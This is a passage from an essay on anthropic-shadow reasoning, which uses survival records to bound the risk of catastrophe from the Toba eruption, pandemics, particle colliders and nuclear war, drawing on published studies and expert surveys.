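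Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, looked for the effects in the mud of Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. Two layers can form there each year. In the cool, dry season, wind and cold stir the water and bring up nutrients that feed a bloom of algae, whose glassy shells leave a pale layer. A dark layer forms during the rest of the year.

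Ash from Toba forms a band about 0.3 mm thick in this mud. For about 260 years before the eruption, the pale layers had been faint or missing. The first pale layer after the eruption was about 1.2 mm thick, a sign that the surface had cooled enough for the water to mix deeply. The next dark layer was thin, which suggests poor rains. The disturbance lasted less than two years, and pale layers of similar thickness formed in later decades with no eruption to explain them. Park and colleagues estimate that Toba cooled the region by at most about 0.5°C and conclude that it probably did little harm to people in Africa.

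People in south-eastern Arabia may have fared worse. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) describes a gap in the archaeological record there between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and suggests that Toba may have helped wipe out the population. But a 20,000-year gap is hard to attribute to one eruption, and the loss of a regional population is far from human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the wider research and reports that Toba now seems unlikely to have brought humans close to extinction. Volcanologists also doubt that any single eruption could wipe out humanity.

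Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that most great apes also show no population crash at the time of the eruption, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. A defender of the anthropic shadow could object that human survivors were bound to find only survivable eruptions in their past, but this objection doesn't apply to the evidence from other apes, because we would still be here to observe it if gorillas had nearly died out.

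The 10% chance of survival in the 2010 paper's Toba example therefore looks much too low. Raising it to 90% reduces the overconfidence factor from 5.5 to 1.06.

### Risks that have grown

The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Some natural risks have probably fallen, because humans now live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, and this makes the bounds more conservative. But our long survival does not guarantee that a risk that has grown recently is still low, and it provides no evidence about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear weapons.

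Disease is the hardest case to classify. Baum takes up David Manheim's 2018 argument against using history to show that natural pandemics pose little risk. For most of the past, people lived in small, scattered groups, so a pathogen could have killed everyone it reached and then died out with them, without leaving a clear trace for archaeologists. The same pathogen could spread worldwide today.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a pathogen capable of killing everyone it reaches appears once every 10,000 years, and that in prehistory each one reached only 1% of humanity. The species would have survived about 20 of them in 200,000 years. If such a pathogen could now reach everyone, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 10,000 a year, which is above even the strictest bound. The age of the species would not have revealed this risk. An anthropic shadow has little to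 do with the missing evidence, because survivors in other groups were alive to record the deaths but had no way to know of them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could make a natural disease more dangerous, but they think their bounds are still useful. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the earlier risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the bound from the genus *Homo* is right. Human activity would then account for most of the risk, even if the disease had a natural origin.

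Travel may not have increased pandemic risk overall. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a model by Oxford researchers in which mild outbreaks spread between groups and leave the whole population better protected against deadlier ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction, since it would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. Manheim's argument shows only that we can't determine the risk from the historical record, not that the risk is high.

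Baum extends the argument to other hazards. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, which disrupted telegraph systems, comes perhaps once every 100 to 500 years. For nearly all of human history such storms harmed nobody, but today one could damage power grids and satellites across much of the world.

The record is even weaker evidence about the collapse of civilization, which Baum thinks may matter nearly as much as extinction. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, so the method that gave 1 in 87,000 gives an upper bound of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% per century. Even that bound is probably too low, because it holds only if a society dependent on electricity and global trade is no more fragile than the first farming villages were.

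## Vacuum decay and the safety of particle colliders

Humanity's long survival is no evidence about dangers that people have only recently created. Physicists have argued since 1983 that particle colliders, although recent, pose no new danger. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting each other and other matter for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could cause a disaster, they should have done so already. But this is also an argument from survival, so the anthropic shadow might undermine it.

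### Three feared disasters

The subject reached the newspapers in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), people asked whether the machine might make black holes, and the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He added that it might make strangelets, and although he thought a disaster implausible, the questions multiplied. Wilczek later helped Jaffe, Busza and colleagues write the laboratory's safety study. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examines three possible disasters.

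Vacuum decay is a change of empty space into a state of lower energy. Empty space is full of fields, and the vacuum is the state in which they seem to have the least energy. It may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside with a deeper valley beyond the next ridge. If the fields in one tiny region crossed the energy barrier, a bubble of the lower-energy state would form and spread at nearly the speed of light. Particles inside it would have different properties, and no known form of matter would survive.

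Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two lighter kinds found in ordinary atoms. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing. This could happen at RHIC only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collisions could make such lumps, and the lumps had a negative charge. Jaffe and his co-authors think each of these conditions is unlikely.

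The third is a microscopic black hole that swallows the Earth. By the Brookhaven estimate, gravity in RHIC's collisions is about 10²² times too weak to make one. The question arose again with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, because in some speculative theories extra dimensions of space make gravity much stronger at short distances. Even if one of these theories is right, a black hole that small should evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, so a disaster would require both the extra dimensions and a mistake in basic quantum theory.

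### Counting nature's collisions

Piet Hut and Martin Rees made the 1983 argument about vacuum decay by counting the natural collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which something travelling at the speed of light could have reached us by now. A bubble that started anywhere in that region would already have arrived. They found about 100,000 collisions with energies of at least 100 million TeV (trillion electronvolts), around seven million times the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV. Hut recounts in *Vacuum Stability* that he extended the argument to heavy nuclei in 1984.

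Jaffe and colleagues updated the count for RHIC. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at comparable energies have taken place in our past light cone, and RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC destroys the vacuum. But RHIC uses gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a collision needs two such nuclei. This lowers the count by a factor of 10¹⁰ and raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Their formula also corrects for the weight of the nuclei, but they leave that correction out here. Including it would raise the bound to about 6 × 10⁻²⁵.

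By the rule of succession, the chance of a disaster in m more trials after n safe ones is about m/n. Dividing by n treats our survival of those n trials as evidence that disaster is unlikely.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) do a similar calculation for the Earth in CERN's safety study, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. A cosmic ray striking a stationary target needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have struck the Earth since it formed, while about 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors. Cosmic rays have thus repeated the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, about a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

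### Evidence from other planets and stars

Tegmark and Bostrom object that at least the first of these figures gives false comfort, because observers could only find that their own planet had survived. They look instead at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. If another planet in the solar system had collapsed into a black hole, it would still pull on its neighbours, and astronomers would have noticed an invisible mass. Some planets around other stars block part of their star's light when they pass in front of it, so those planets haven't collapsed either. Many stars have also survived for more than 10 billion years.

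Even a small amount of this external evidence is useful. The seven other planets in the solar system have each lasted about 4.6 billion years, or 32 billion planet-years in total. By the rule of three, the rate of such disasters is below about one per 11 billion years for each planet. This calculation does not depend on the Earth's survival, unless the destruction of one planet would also have destroyed ours.

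The safety argument from cosmic rays has a separate problem, unrelated to observers. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, whatever it makes flies onward at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so some of the products may be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The Earth's survival of any fast black holes made by cosmic rays therefore doesn't necessarily show that it would survive slow ones made in a collider.

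Electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, but neutral ones would pass through both. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars. They assumed that Hawking radiation doesn't happen and calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow, which depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. Because the two ranges overlap, they leave no dangerous case.

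The argument is harder to make at higher energies. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated it for a proposed machine about seven times as powerful as the LHC. Neutron stars could stop almost any black hole, but their magnetic fields drain energy from incoming cosmic rays before the rays reach the surface, so white dwarfs again provide the better limits. These limits rule out stable charged black holes, and also stable neutral ones if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV. They leave a gap between 7.3 TeV and 14 TeV, above which the collider could not make black holes at all. Better data on cosmic rays could close this gap. It matters only if black holes don't evaporate, which almost no physicist believes.

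### Why strangelets were harder to rule out

For strangelets, the Brookhaven study relied partly on the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times without converting the Moon into strange matter. But those collisions were at the energies of an older Brookhaven machine, not RHIC's, and a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar soil before it could do any damage.

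*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* avoids the problem of speed by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space. Some of these would leave strangelets nearly at rest, which would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. However, a strangelet that lasted just over a ten-millionth of a second would decay long before it reached a star but could still cause a catastrophe at RHIC.

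In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) examines such loopholes and notes that the Brookhaven team came to accept that strangelets with unfortunate enough properties would evade all the observational bounds. The team replied that a loophole doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. That is fair, but it means that the case for safety rested more on theory than on the Moon's survival.

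RHIC's results later strengthened the case that colliders are unlikely to make strangelets. According to Ellis and colleagues, the mix of particles from its collisions matches what would be expected at a temperature of 1.6 trillion degrees. Strangelets would hold together about as weakly as ordinary nuclei, so making one at that temperature would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Collisions at the LHC are at least as hot and have a lower density of the ingredients, so strangelets are even less likely there. These measurements should persuade even someone who thinks that the Earth's survival after RHIC began running is no evidence of safety.

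### Why nobody sees vacuum decay coming

We can't use the survival of planets and old stars to estimate the rate of vacuum decay. A bubble of decayed vacuum expands at about the speed of light, so it would reach us at the same moment as the light showing that it had destroyed a star. Every observer therefore sees an undamaged sky, whatever the rate of decay.

A bubble might give some warning if gas and other matter slowed it slightly, and Sengupta, Stojkovic and Dai (2025) calculate the effects in *The Signals of Doomsday I*. A bubble that began a million light years away and travelled 1 km/s slower than light would arrive about three years after its first signals, which would include a burst of neutrinos and high-energy light. Because three years is so short compared with the million years of travel, nearly everyone in the bubble's path would still see nothing unusual. The absence of a signal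 is therefore hardly evidence that no bubble is coming.

### A bound from the Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom used a different kind of evidence, the date when the Earth formed. Suppose that vacuum decay sterilises a given region of space once every τ years on average. The chance that a region lasts until time t after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, planets that formed early are much more likely to have survived long enough to produce observers. With τ at one billion years, a planet that formed four billion years before the Earth would have been about 55 times (e⁴) more likely to do so. So if decay were frequent, we should expect to live earlier in the universe's history, on a planet that formed before the Earth did.

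To turn this into a bound, let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t. Observers who evolve a further s years after their planet forms need their region to last until t + s, and the chance of that splits into two parts:

e^(−(t + s)/τ) = e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ)

The second part is the same whenever the planet formed, so it cancels, and the comparison does not depend on how long intelligence takes to evolve. The formation dates that observers find are distributed in proportion to f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

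Tegmark and Bostrom took f(t) from an existing model of planet formation, which accounts for the slow build-up of heavy elements and for exploding stars. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen inhabited planet formed at least as late as Earth did, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

A cruder model gives almost the same answers. It assumes that habitable planets began to form 1.6 billion years after the Big Bang, a date chosen to match those answers, and have formed at a steady rate since. The chance of a formation date of 9.1 billion years or later is then e^(−7.5/τ), with τ in billions of years. This equals 5% when τ is 7.5/ln(20), or 2.5, 1% when τ is 1.6, and 0.1% when τ is 1.1. Tegmark and Bostrom report these limits at 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence.

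They assume a constant rate of decay and estimate that uncertainty about planet formation could change the results by about 20%. Their method also treats the Earth as a random draw from all inhabited planets, much as SSA does.

### Thomas's simpler bound

Thomas thinks this calculation is needlessly complicated. It takes as given that observers evolved on Earth before any decay reached it, but that fact is itself evidence that decay is rare. The full evidence is that the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, that observers took about another 4.5 billion years to evolve, and that no decay has reached us in 13.7 billion years. The probabilities of the first two don't depend on τ, so the likelihood is a constant times e^(−13.7/τ). The Earth's late formation therefore gives no further evidence about τ once the full period of survival is counted.

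Setting e^(−13.7/τ) to 5% gives a limit of about 4.6 billion years, which Thomas rounds down to 4.5. The same formula gives the other limits in the last column.

| Confidence | Typical time between catastrophes, from late formation | From survival alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | more than 2.5 billion years | more than 4.6 billion years |
| 99% | more than 1.6 billion years | more than 3.0 billion years |
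| 99.9% | more than 1.1 billion years | more than 2.0 billion years |

The anthropic shadow is most defensible for vacuum decay, because the laws of physics may well set the same rate everywhere. Someone who accepts the shadow here can't use Thomas's figures but can still use Tegmark and Bostrom's, which differ from Thomas's by a factor of less than two. Even the lowest figure in the table implies a risk of about one in 11 million per century, so the disagreement hardly matters for this purpose.

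### From the natural rate to a collider

The bound on natural catastrophes also limits the risk from colliders. Tegmark and Bostrom put the natural rate at no more than about one per billion years, or 10⁻⁹ a year, with 99.9% confidence. They assume, based on the Brookhaven study, that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing by 1,000 gives a collider risk of at most 10⁻¹² a year.

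For vacuum decay, the factor of 1,000 is extremely cautious. CERN estimates that the visible universe repeats the LHC's entire programme about 3 × 10¹³ times a second, or 10²¹ times a year. Using that ratio would give a risk of very roughly 10⁻³⁰ for the whole programme. Neither figure includes the chance that the argument itself is mistaken, which is surely greater than one in a trillion.

### Whether the vacuum is unstable at all

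None of these bounds depends on knowing whether our vacuum can decay, though current theory suggests it might. The stability of the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, is very sensitive to the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. If the top quark is heavy enough, the Higgs field has a state with lower energy than our vacuum at enormous field strengths.

The measurements are close to the dividing line. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable if the top quark's mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV (a GeV is a thousandth of a TeV). *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) cites a measured value of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV and concludes that a stable vacuum is still possible.

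*Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) favours a metastable vacuum, partly because of a more precise figure for the top quark's mass, 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV. That figure would have to be wrong by 5.1 standard deviations for the vacuum to be stable, compared with 1.9 for the less precise one. But experimenters obtain the more precise figure by comparing their data with simulated collisions, and it isn't clear exactly how it relates to the mass needed to calculate the vacuum's stability. These results also assume that no undiscovered particles affect that stability at higher energies.

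On the standard calculation, the vacuum is metastable but would last far longer than the present age of the universe. In *Cosmic Lockdown*, Christie, Joo and colleagues (2025) find that a field's interactions with its surroundings can strongly suppress its tunnelling from one state to another, which suggests the vacuum could last even longer. However, Sengupta and colleagues discuss the possibility that tiny black holes from the early universe, if any exist, could trigger decay much sooner.

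Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists how likely it is that the vacuum is metastable, and 20 replied. The average answer was 45.6%, but opinions varied widely. Seven gave 70% or more because current theory predicts metastability, seven gave 10% or less, mostly because they distrust the theory at the relevant energies, and six answered 50%, often to say that nobody can know.

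### If the collider keeps breaking down

A fault shut down the LHC within days of its start in 2008. This encouraged an argument, often made as a joke, that repeated breakdowns should make us suspect the machine is deadly. If a working LHC would destroy the world, the only people left to think about it would be those whose LHC failed.

Suppose a collider that works would be fatal in 1,000 worlds and harmless in another 1,000. In both groups, the machine has a 10% chance of breaking down when people switch it on. Afterwards, 100 of the deadly worlds are left, all with broken machines, and all 1,000 harmless worlds are left, 100 of them with broken machines. People with a broken collider are therefore equally common in both groups, so the breakdown gives them no evidence about which group they are in.

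A breakdown doesn't change the odds that the collider is deadly, because two effects cancel out, as they did for Jack's eruptions. Among survivors, a breakdown is certain in the deadly worlds and has only a 10% chance in the harmless ones, which favours "deadly" by 10 to 1. The argument seems to work because of this effect, but survival itself favours "harmless" by 10 to 1.

Even someone who ignored the evidence from their own survival and started from a probability of one in a trillion that the machine is deadly would need twelve breakdowns in a row to reach even odds. Long before that, the obvious conclusion would be that the engineers had built it badly and that the chance of a breakdown was much higher than 10%.

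A working collider is much better evidence, because nobody would observe one in worlds where running it is fatal. The LHC went on to run for years, and in 2016 Sokolov and Pshirkov wrote that it had found no hint of new physics. Those years of operation refute the idea that any working run is fatal, whatever one thinks about observation selection effects. They don't rule out a very small risk per collision, but cosmic rays provide far stronger evidence against that.

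### Experiments that nature may not have run

Ordinary collisions seem very unlikely to start vacuum decay. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that it would take about 1,000 Higgs particles with the right energy in the same tiny region. A collision between two particles is so unlikely to produce this that it adds no more danger than spontaneous decay does. Strumia also thinks that far more high-energy collisions have occurred than earlier estimates allowed, because most happen at the sources of cosmic rays and not in open space.

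But *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* also speculates about a far more powerful collider that would deliberately create the particles as a wave converging on a single point. Cosmic rays arrive at random and may never have produced such a wave. If so, 10⁴⁷ safe collisions would be no evidence that the first deliberate attempt would be safe.

Stone and colleagues asked the physicists in their survey to suppose that the vacuum is metastable and to estimate the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it decay. Eleven of the 20 said zero, and four of those reasoned that anything people could try must already have happened somewhere, perhaps in the extreme heat of the early universe. Five said 90% or more, because a sufficiently determined civilization could do anything that physics allows. Stone and colleagues stress that the answers have no bearing on the safety of existing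 or planned colliders.

Tegmark and Bostrom's bound has the same limit. It covers accelerators only as long as equivalent events are more common in nature, and it doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered microbes. For the bound to cover any new experiment, natural collisions must have matched its energy, involved the same kinds of particles meeting in the same way, and left the products moving slowly enough to do the same harm.

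## Nuclear war and other human-made risks with a short record

Collisions like those in a collider have happened many times in nature, but nuclear war has no natural equivalent. The only relevant record began in 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second state with nuclear weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since.

Some people think the absence of nuclear war during the Cold War is no evidence at all about the risk. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes their reasoning that if any of several near misses had gone slightly differently, nobody would be here to look back, so peace was the only outcome anyone could have observed.

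### Seventy-seven clean years

For 77 years without a nuclear war, the rule of succession gives a risk of 1/79, or about 1.3% a year. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/77, or 3.9%. The formula that Baum used for natural extinction, 1/(3n), gives 0.43%. Over the next 50 years, these figures imply a 47%, 86% and 20% chance of nuclear war, respectively, so the record is consistent with very different levels of risk.

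The choice of unit hardly matters. If we count 924 months instead of 77 years, the rule of succession gives 1/926 a month, again about 1.3% a year. The bigger problem is that years are not independent trials, because the danger comes in bursts. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably carried more than 10% of all the risk since 1955.

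The upper bound still holds if the risk varies from year to year. Let H be the sum of the yearly hazards. The chance of no war over the whole period is e^(−H), regardless of how the hazard is distributed, and it falls to 5% when H is 3. The upper bound on the average yearly hazard over 77 years is therefore still 3.9%. But the average may not match the risk in any single year. Suppose one year in ten has a crisis with a 10% risk of war, and the risk in every other year is 0.1%. The average is then about 1.1%, far above the risk in a quiet year and far below the risk in a crisis year.

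Leaders, weapons and alliances also change little from one year to the next, so 77 years may amount to only a few separate tests. Conditions have since changed. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) reports that India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale air battle between nuclear-armed states in 2025. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current AI systems could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information during a crisis.

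The absence of another world war does not show that the world has become safer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates history with a constant risk of war and finds that most runs contain a stretch at least as peaceful as the decades after 1940. In that model, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% in any 100 years.

### Why the shadow is small here

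Armstrong argues in *Anthropics made easy?* that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, because survival was more probable if the Cold War was safe. Five of the seven people Armstrong asked about this got it wrong.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow would dispute this, but the disagreement matters little for nuclear war, which would probably leave people alive to remember it. One team of climate modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, but about 3 billion would survive. Another team expects much less smoke and a milder effect.

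If the probability Q that observers would survive a nuclear war, or re-emerge after it, is 90%, the overconfidence factor is at most 1/Q, or about 1.11. Multiplying by this maximum would raise the estimate from 1.3% to 1.4% a year and the upper bound from 3.9% to 4.3%.

We get the same result if we take survival for granted. If the risk of war were 10% a year, the chance of 77 years without one would be 0.9⁷⁷, or about 1 in 3,300. Only one war in ten would be fatal, so observers would have a 0.99 chance of surviving each year. Among worlds that still have observers, the chance of no war in 77 years would be (0.9/0.99)⁷⁷, or about 1 in 1,500. Someone who learns nothing from survival can still rule out a risk of 10% a year, because most survivors would remember a war.

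This also limits the risk of a war that kills everyone. If one nuclear war in ten would do so, the upper bound for such wars is a tenth of 4.3%, or 0.43% a year. Nobody would have survived to observe a fatal war, but the absence of survivable ones is evidence that both kinds are rare.

In *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, one commenter argues that the decades without nuclear war are weaker evidence for someone whose family lived in Washington than for a New Zealander, who could probably have observed either a war or its absence. But the two can share everything they know. If Thomas is right about Jack and Jill, they should then agree, and the New Zealander's estimate needs almost no correction.

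The anthropic shadow may be larger if we count people instead of worlds. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* suggests that the bias is then roughly the ratio of today's population to the population there would have been after a war. If there are 8 billion people today and there would have been 3 billion after a war, the ratio is about 2.7.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, goes further by counting only observers who can understand the idea of an anthropic shadow. A nuclear war would destroy the main universities, so Turchin treats it as equivalent to the extinction of those observers. This makes Q close to zero, but it depends on the kind of narrow reference class that Crisford criticised.

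Even so, Turchin uses the record to compare three hypotheses, on which the median time to a nuclear war is 10, 100 or 1,000 years. He argues that 75 years without one favour the middle hypothesis. Survival alone favours 100 years over 10 by about 108 to 1, but it also slightly favours 1,000 years over 100. Turchin rejects 1,000 years using a version of the doomsday argument, that it would be surprising to find ourselves so early in such a long period.

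### What near misses add

Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A long run of tails is weak evidence about the risk, but how the coin landed is also evidence. If it sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, the risk is probably higher than the results alone suggest.

Hellman gives the Concorde airliner as an example of a danger that people could have seen in this way. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank, so the first two steps had happened many times before the crash.

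In October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba, not knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain thought a world war might have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him down. Hellman thinks about 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the submarine would have used the torpedo.

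In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that a global nuclear war might already have happened if not for Petrov and the Soviet submarine officer Vasilii Arkhipov.

We can turn such cases into an estimate by multiplying how often they happen by the chance that each one leads to nuclear war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the only crisis that serious in 77 years, which gives a rate of 0.013 a year. The chance of escalation is much harder to estimate. Hellman reports that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 in 100 for the Cuban crisis, while Kennedy put it between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2.

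| Chance that such a crisis becomes a war | Resulting risk per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (Bundy) | 0.013% |
| 1 in 3 (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.43% |
| 1 in 2 (Kennedy's higher figure) | 0.65% |

The result varies by a factor of 50 depending only on a judgement about one event. Smaller incidents require more judgements. Hellman's 25% is only the chance that the submarine would have fired, so someone also has to estimate the chance that one nuclear torpedo would have started a full-scale war. For the 1999 confrontation between NATO and Russian troops at Pristina airport, Hellman suggests an initial figure of 50% for one step, because one of two generals thought the risk was worth taking.

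Graves, who uses a similar method, has heard the objection that such numbers are mere speculation. Graves replies that people who refuse to speculate end up acting as if the risk were negligible, which is itself an unrealistic speculation.

Estimating the risk of nuclear war from near misses still takes judgement, however long the list of incidents. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war but gives no probability. Sixty incidents over 77 years is 0.78 a year. If all we know is that none of them escalated, the rule of succession gives a 1/62 chance that the next one will. Multiplying the two gives 1.26% a year, almost exactly the figure from the clean record. A list of ten incidents would give 1.1%. The count makes little difference because the more incidents people have survived, the less dangerous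 each one appears to have been. Near misses add information only when there is separate evidence of how close they came to war.

The clean record also limits how dangerous the incidents can have been. In a 2021 podcast that *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes, the host, Julia Galef, said she would have given many near misses a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, but that avoiding war every time would then have taken a surprising amount of luck. The chance of surviving 10 such incidents is 5.6%, and the chance of surviving 20 is 0.3%. Galef took this as a reason to doubt the estimates, and her guest, Toby Ord, agreed that the method can easily go wrong.

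### Near misses as an argument for the shadow

The other possibility is that the estimates are right and survivors were bound to look back on a lucky history. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* defends this view on the assumption that many versions of our world exist. Its examples include a 1980 fuel explosion in Arkansas that threw a nine-megaton warhead out of its silo without detonating it. The essay treats four incidents as coin flips, giving a 6.25% chance of getting through all of them. After allowing for other dangers, it supposes that 95% of worlds had a nuclear catastrophe before 2020 and that each of these lost 95% of its population.

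On those figures, 51% of the people alive afterwards live in worlds that escaped war, so a history like ours would be quite ordinary even though the risk was enormous. But if we count worlds with observers instead of people, and 90% of wars leave observers, only 5.5% of those worlds escaped war, barely more than the 5% we would expect without selection.

The choice of rule for self-locating evidence matters here too. Suppose the alternative hypothesis is that only 5% of worlds had a catastrophe. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), living in an undamaged world favours the lower risk by 19 to 1. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), applied to the people alive afterwards, it favours the lower risk by only 1.9 to 1. The shadow described in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* is therefore real, but it requires many worlds, enormous loss of life and a rule like SSA. Its author is only about 60%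 sure that the required worlds exist and that most of them had a catastrophe.

Secrecy has probably hidden more near misses than observer selection has. Americans did not learn about the submarine's nuclear torpedo for 40 years, or about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba for 30. These delays would have occurred even if nuclear war couldn't kill anyone, so observer selection doesn't explain them.

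### What experts and forecasters expect

Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. He considers 10% too high because there has been no such war, and 0.1% too low because 1,000 years would include about 15 crises like the one in 1962. Using Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance that such a crisis leads to war, at least one of the 15 would almost certainly do so. Using Bundy's estimate, the chance would be only 14%, so the lower end of Hellman's range depends on whose estimate is more accurate.

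Forecasters give lower figures. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median answer was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public gave 10%. These forecasts cover only very destructive wars, whereas the clean record covers any use of nuclear weapons in war.

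Nobody can easily check which group is right. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that nuclear attacks and near misses have been far too rare for forecasters to calibrate their judgment. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists forecasts from autumn 2022 of whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance at 16%, and Good Judgment put it at 5% about six weeks later. The year passed without an attack, which favours the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 to 1.

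Estimates of extinction from human activity depend even more on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next century. The largest risks he lists are AI that doesn't share human goals (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in 30). A 2008 survey of specialists gave a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, thought there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad.

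Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that a Lancet commission of 37 experts recently put nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of a list of 17 threats to human health. There is hardly any record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI. Correcting for missing catastrophes can't change a risk estimate much when there has been so little time for any to happen.

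### Turchin's balloon and pin

Turchin is more worried about catastrophes that could already have happened without humans. He argues from "anthropic fragility" that a planet that has survived by luck may be so close to a catastrophe that a small human action could trigger it.

He starts with a hypothetical catastrophe that sterilises a planet with a half-life of 100 million years. The Earth has existed for 45 such periods, so its chance of surviving would be 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 35 trillion. If the half-life were 10 million years, the chance would be about 1 in 10¹³⁵. Even then, the Earth would have a 50% chance of lasting another 10 million years, provided nobody interfered with it.

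Turchin supposes that a catastrophe depends on something that builds up slowly, like the air in a balloon, and becomes unavoidable beyond some threshold. The danger is that unprecedented human interference pushes the planet towards that threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold is, because planets that crossed it have no observers.

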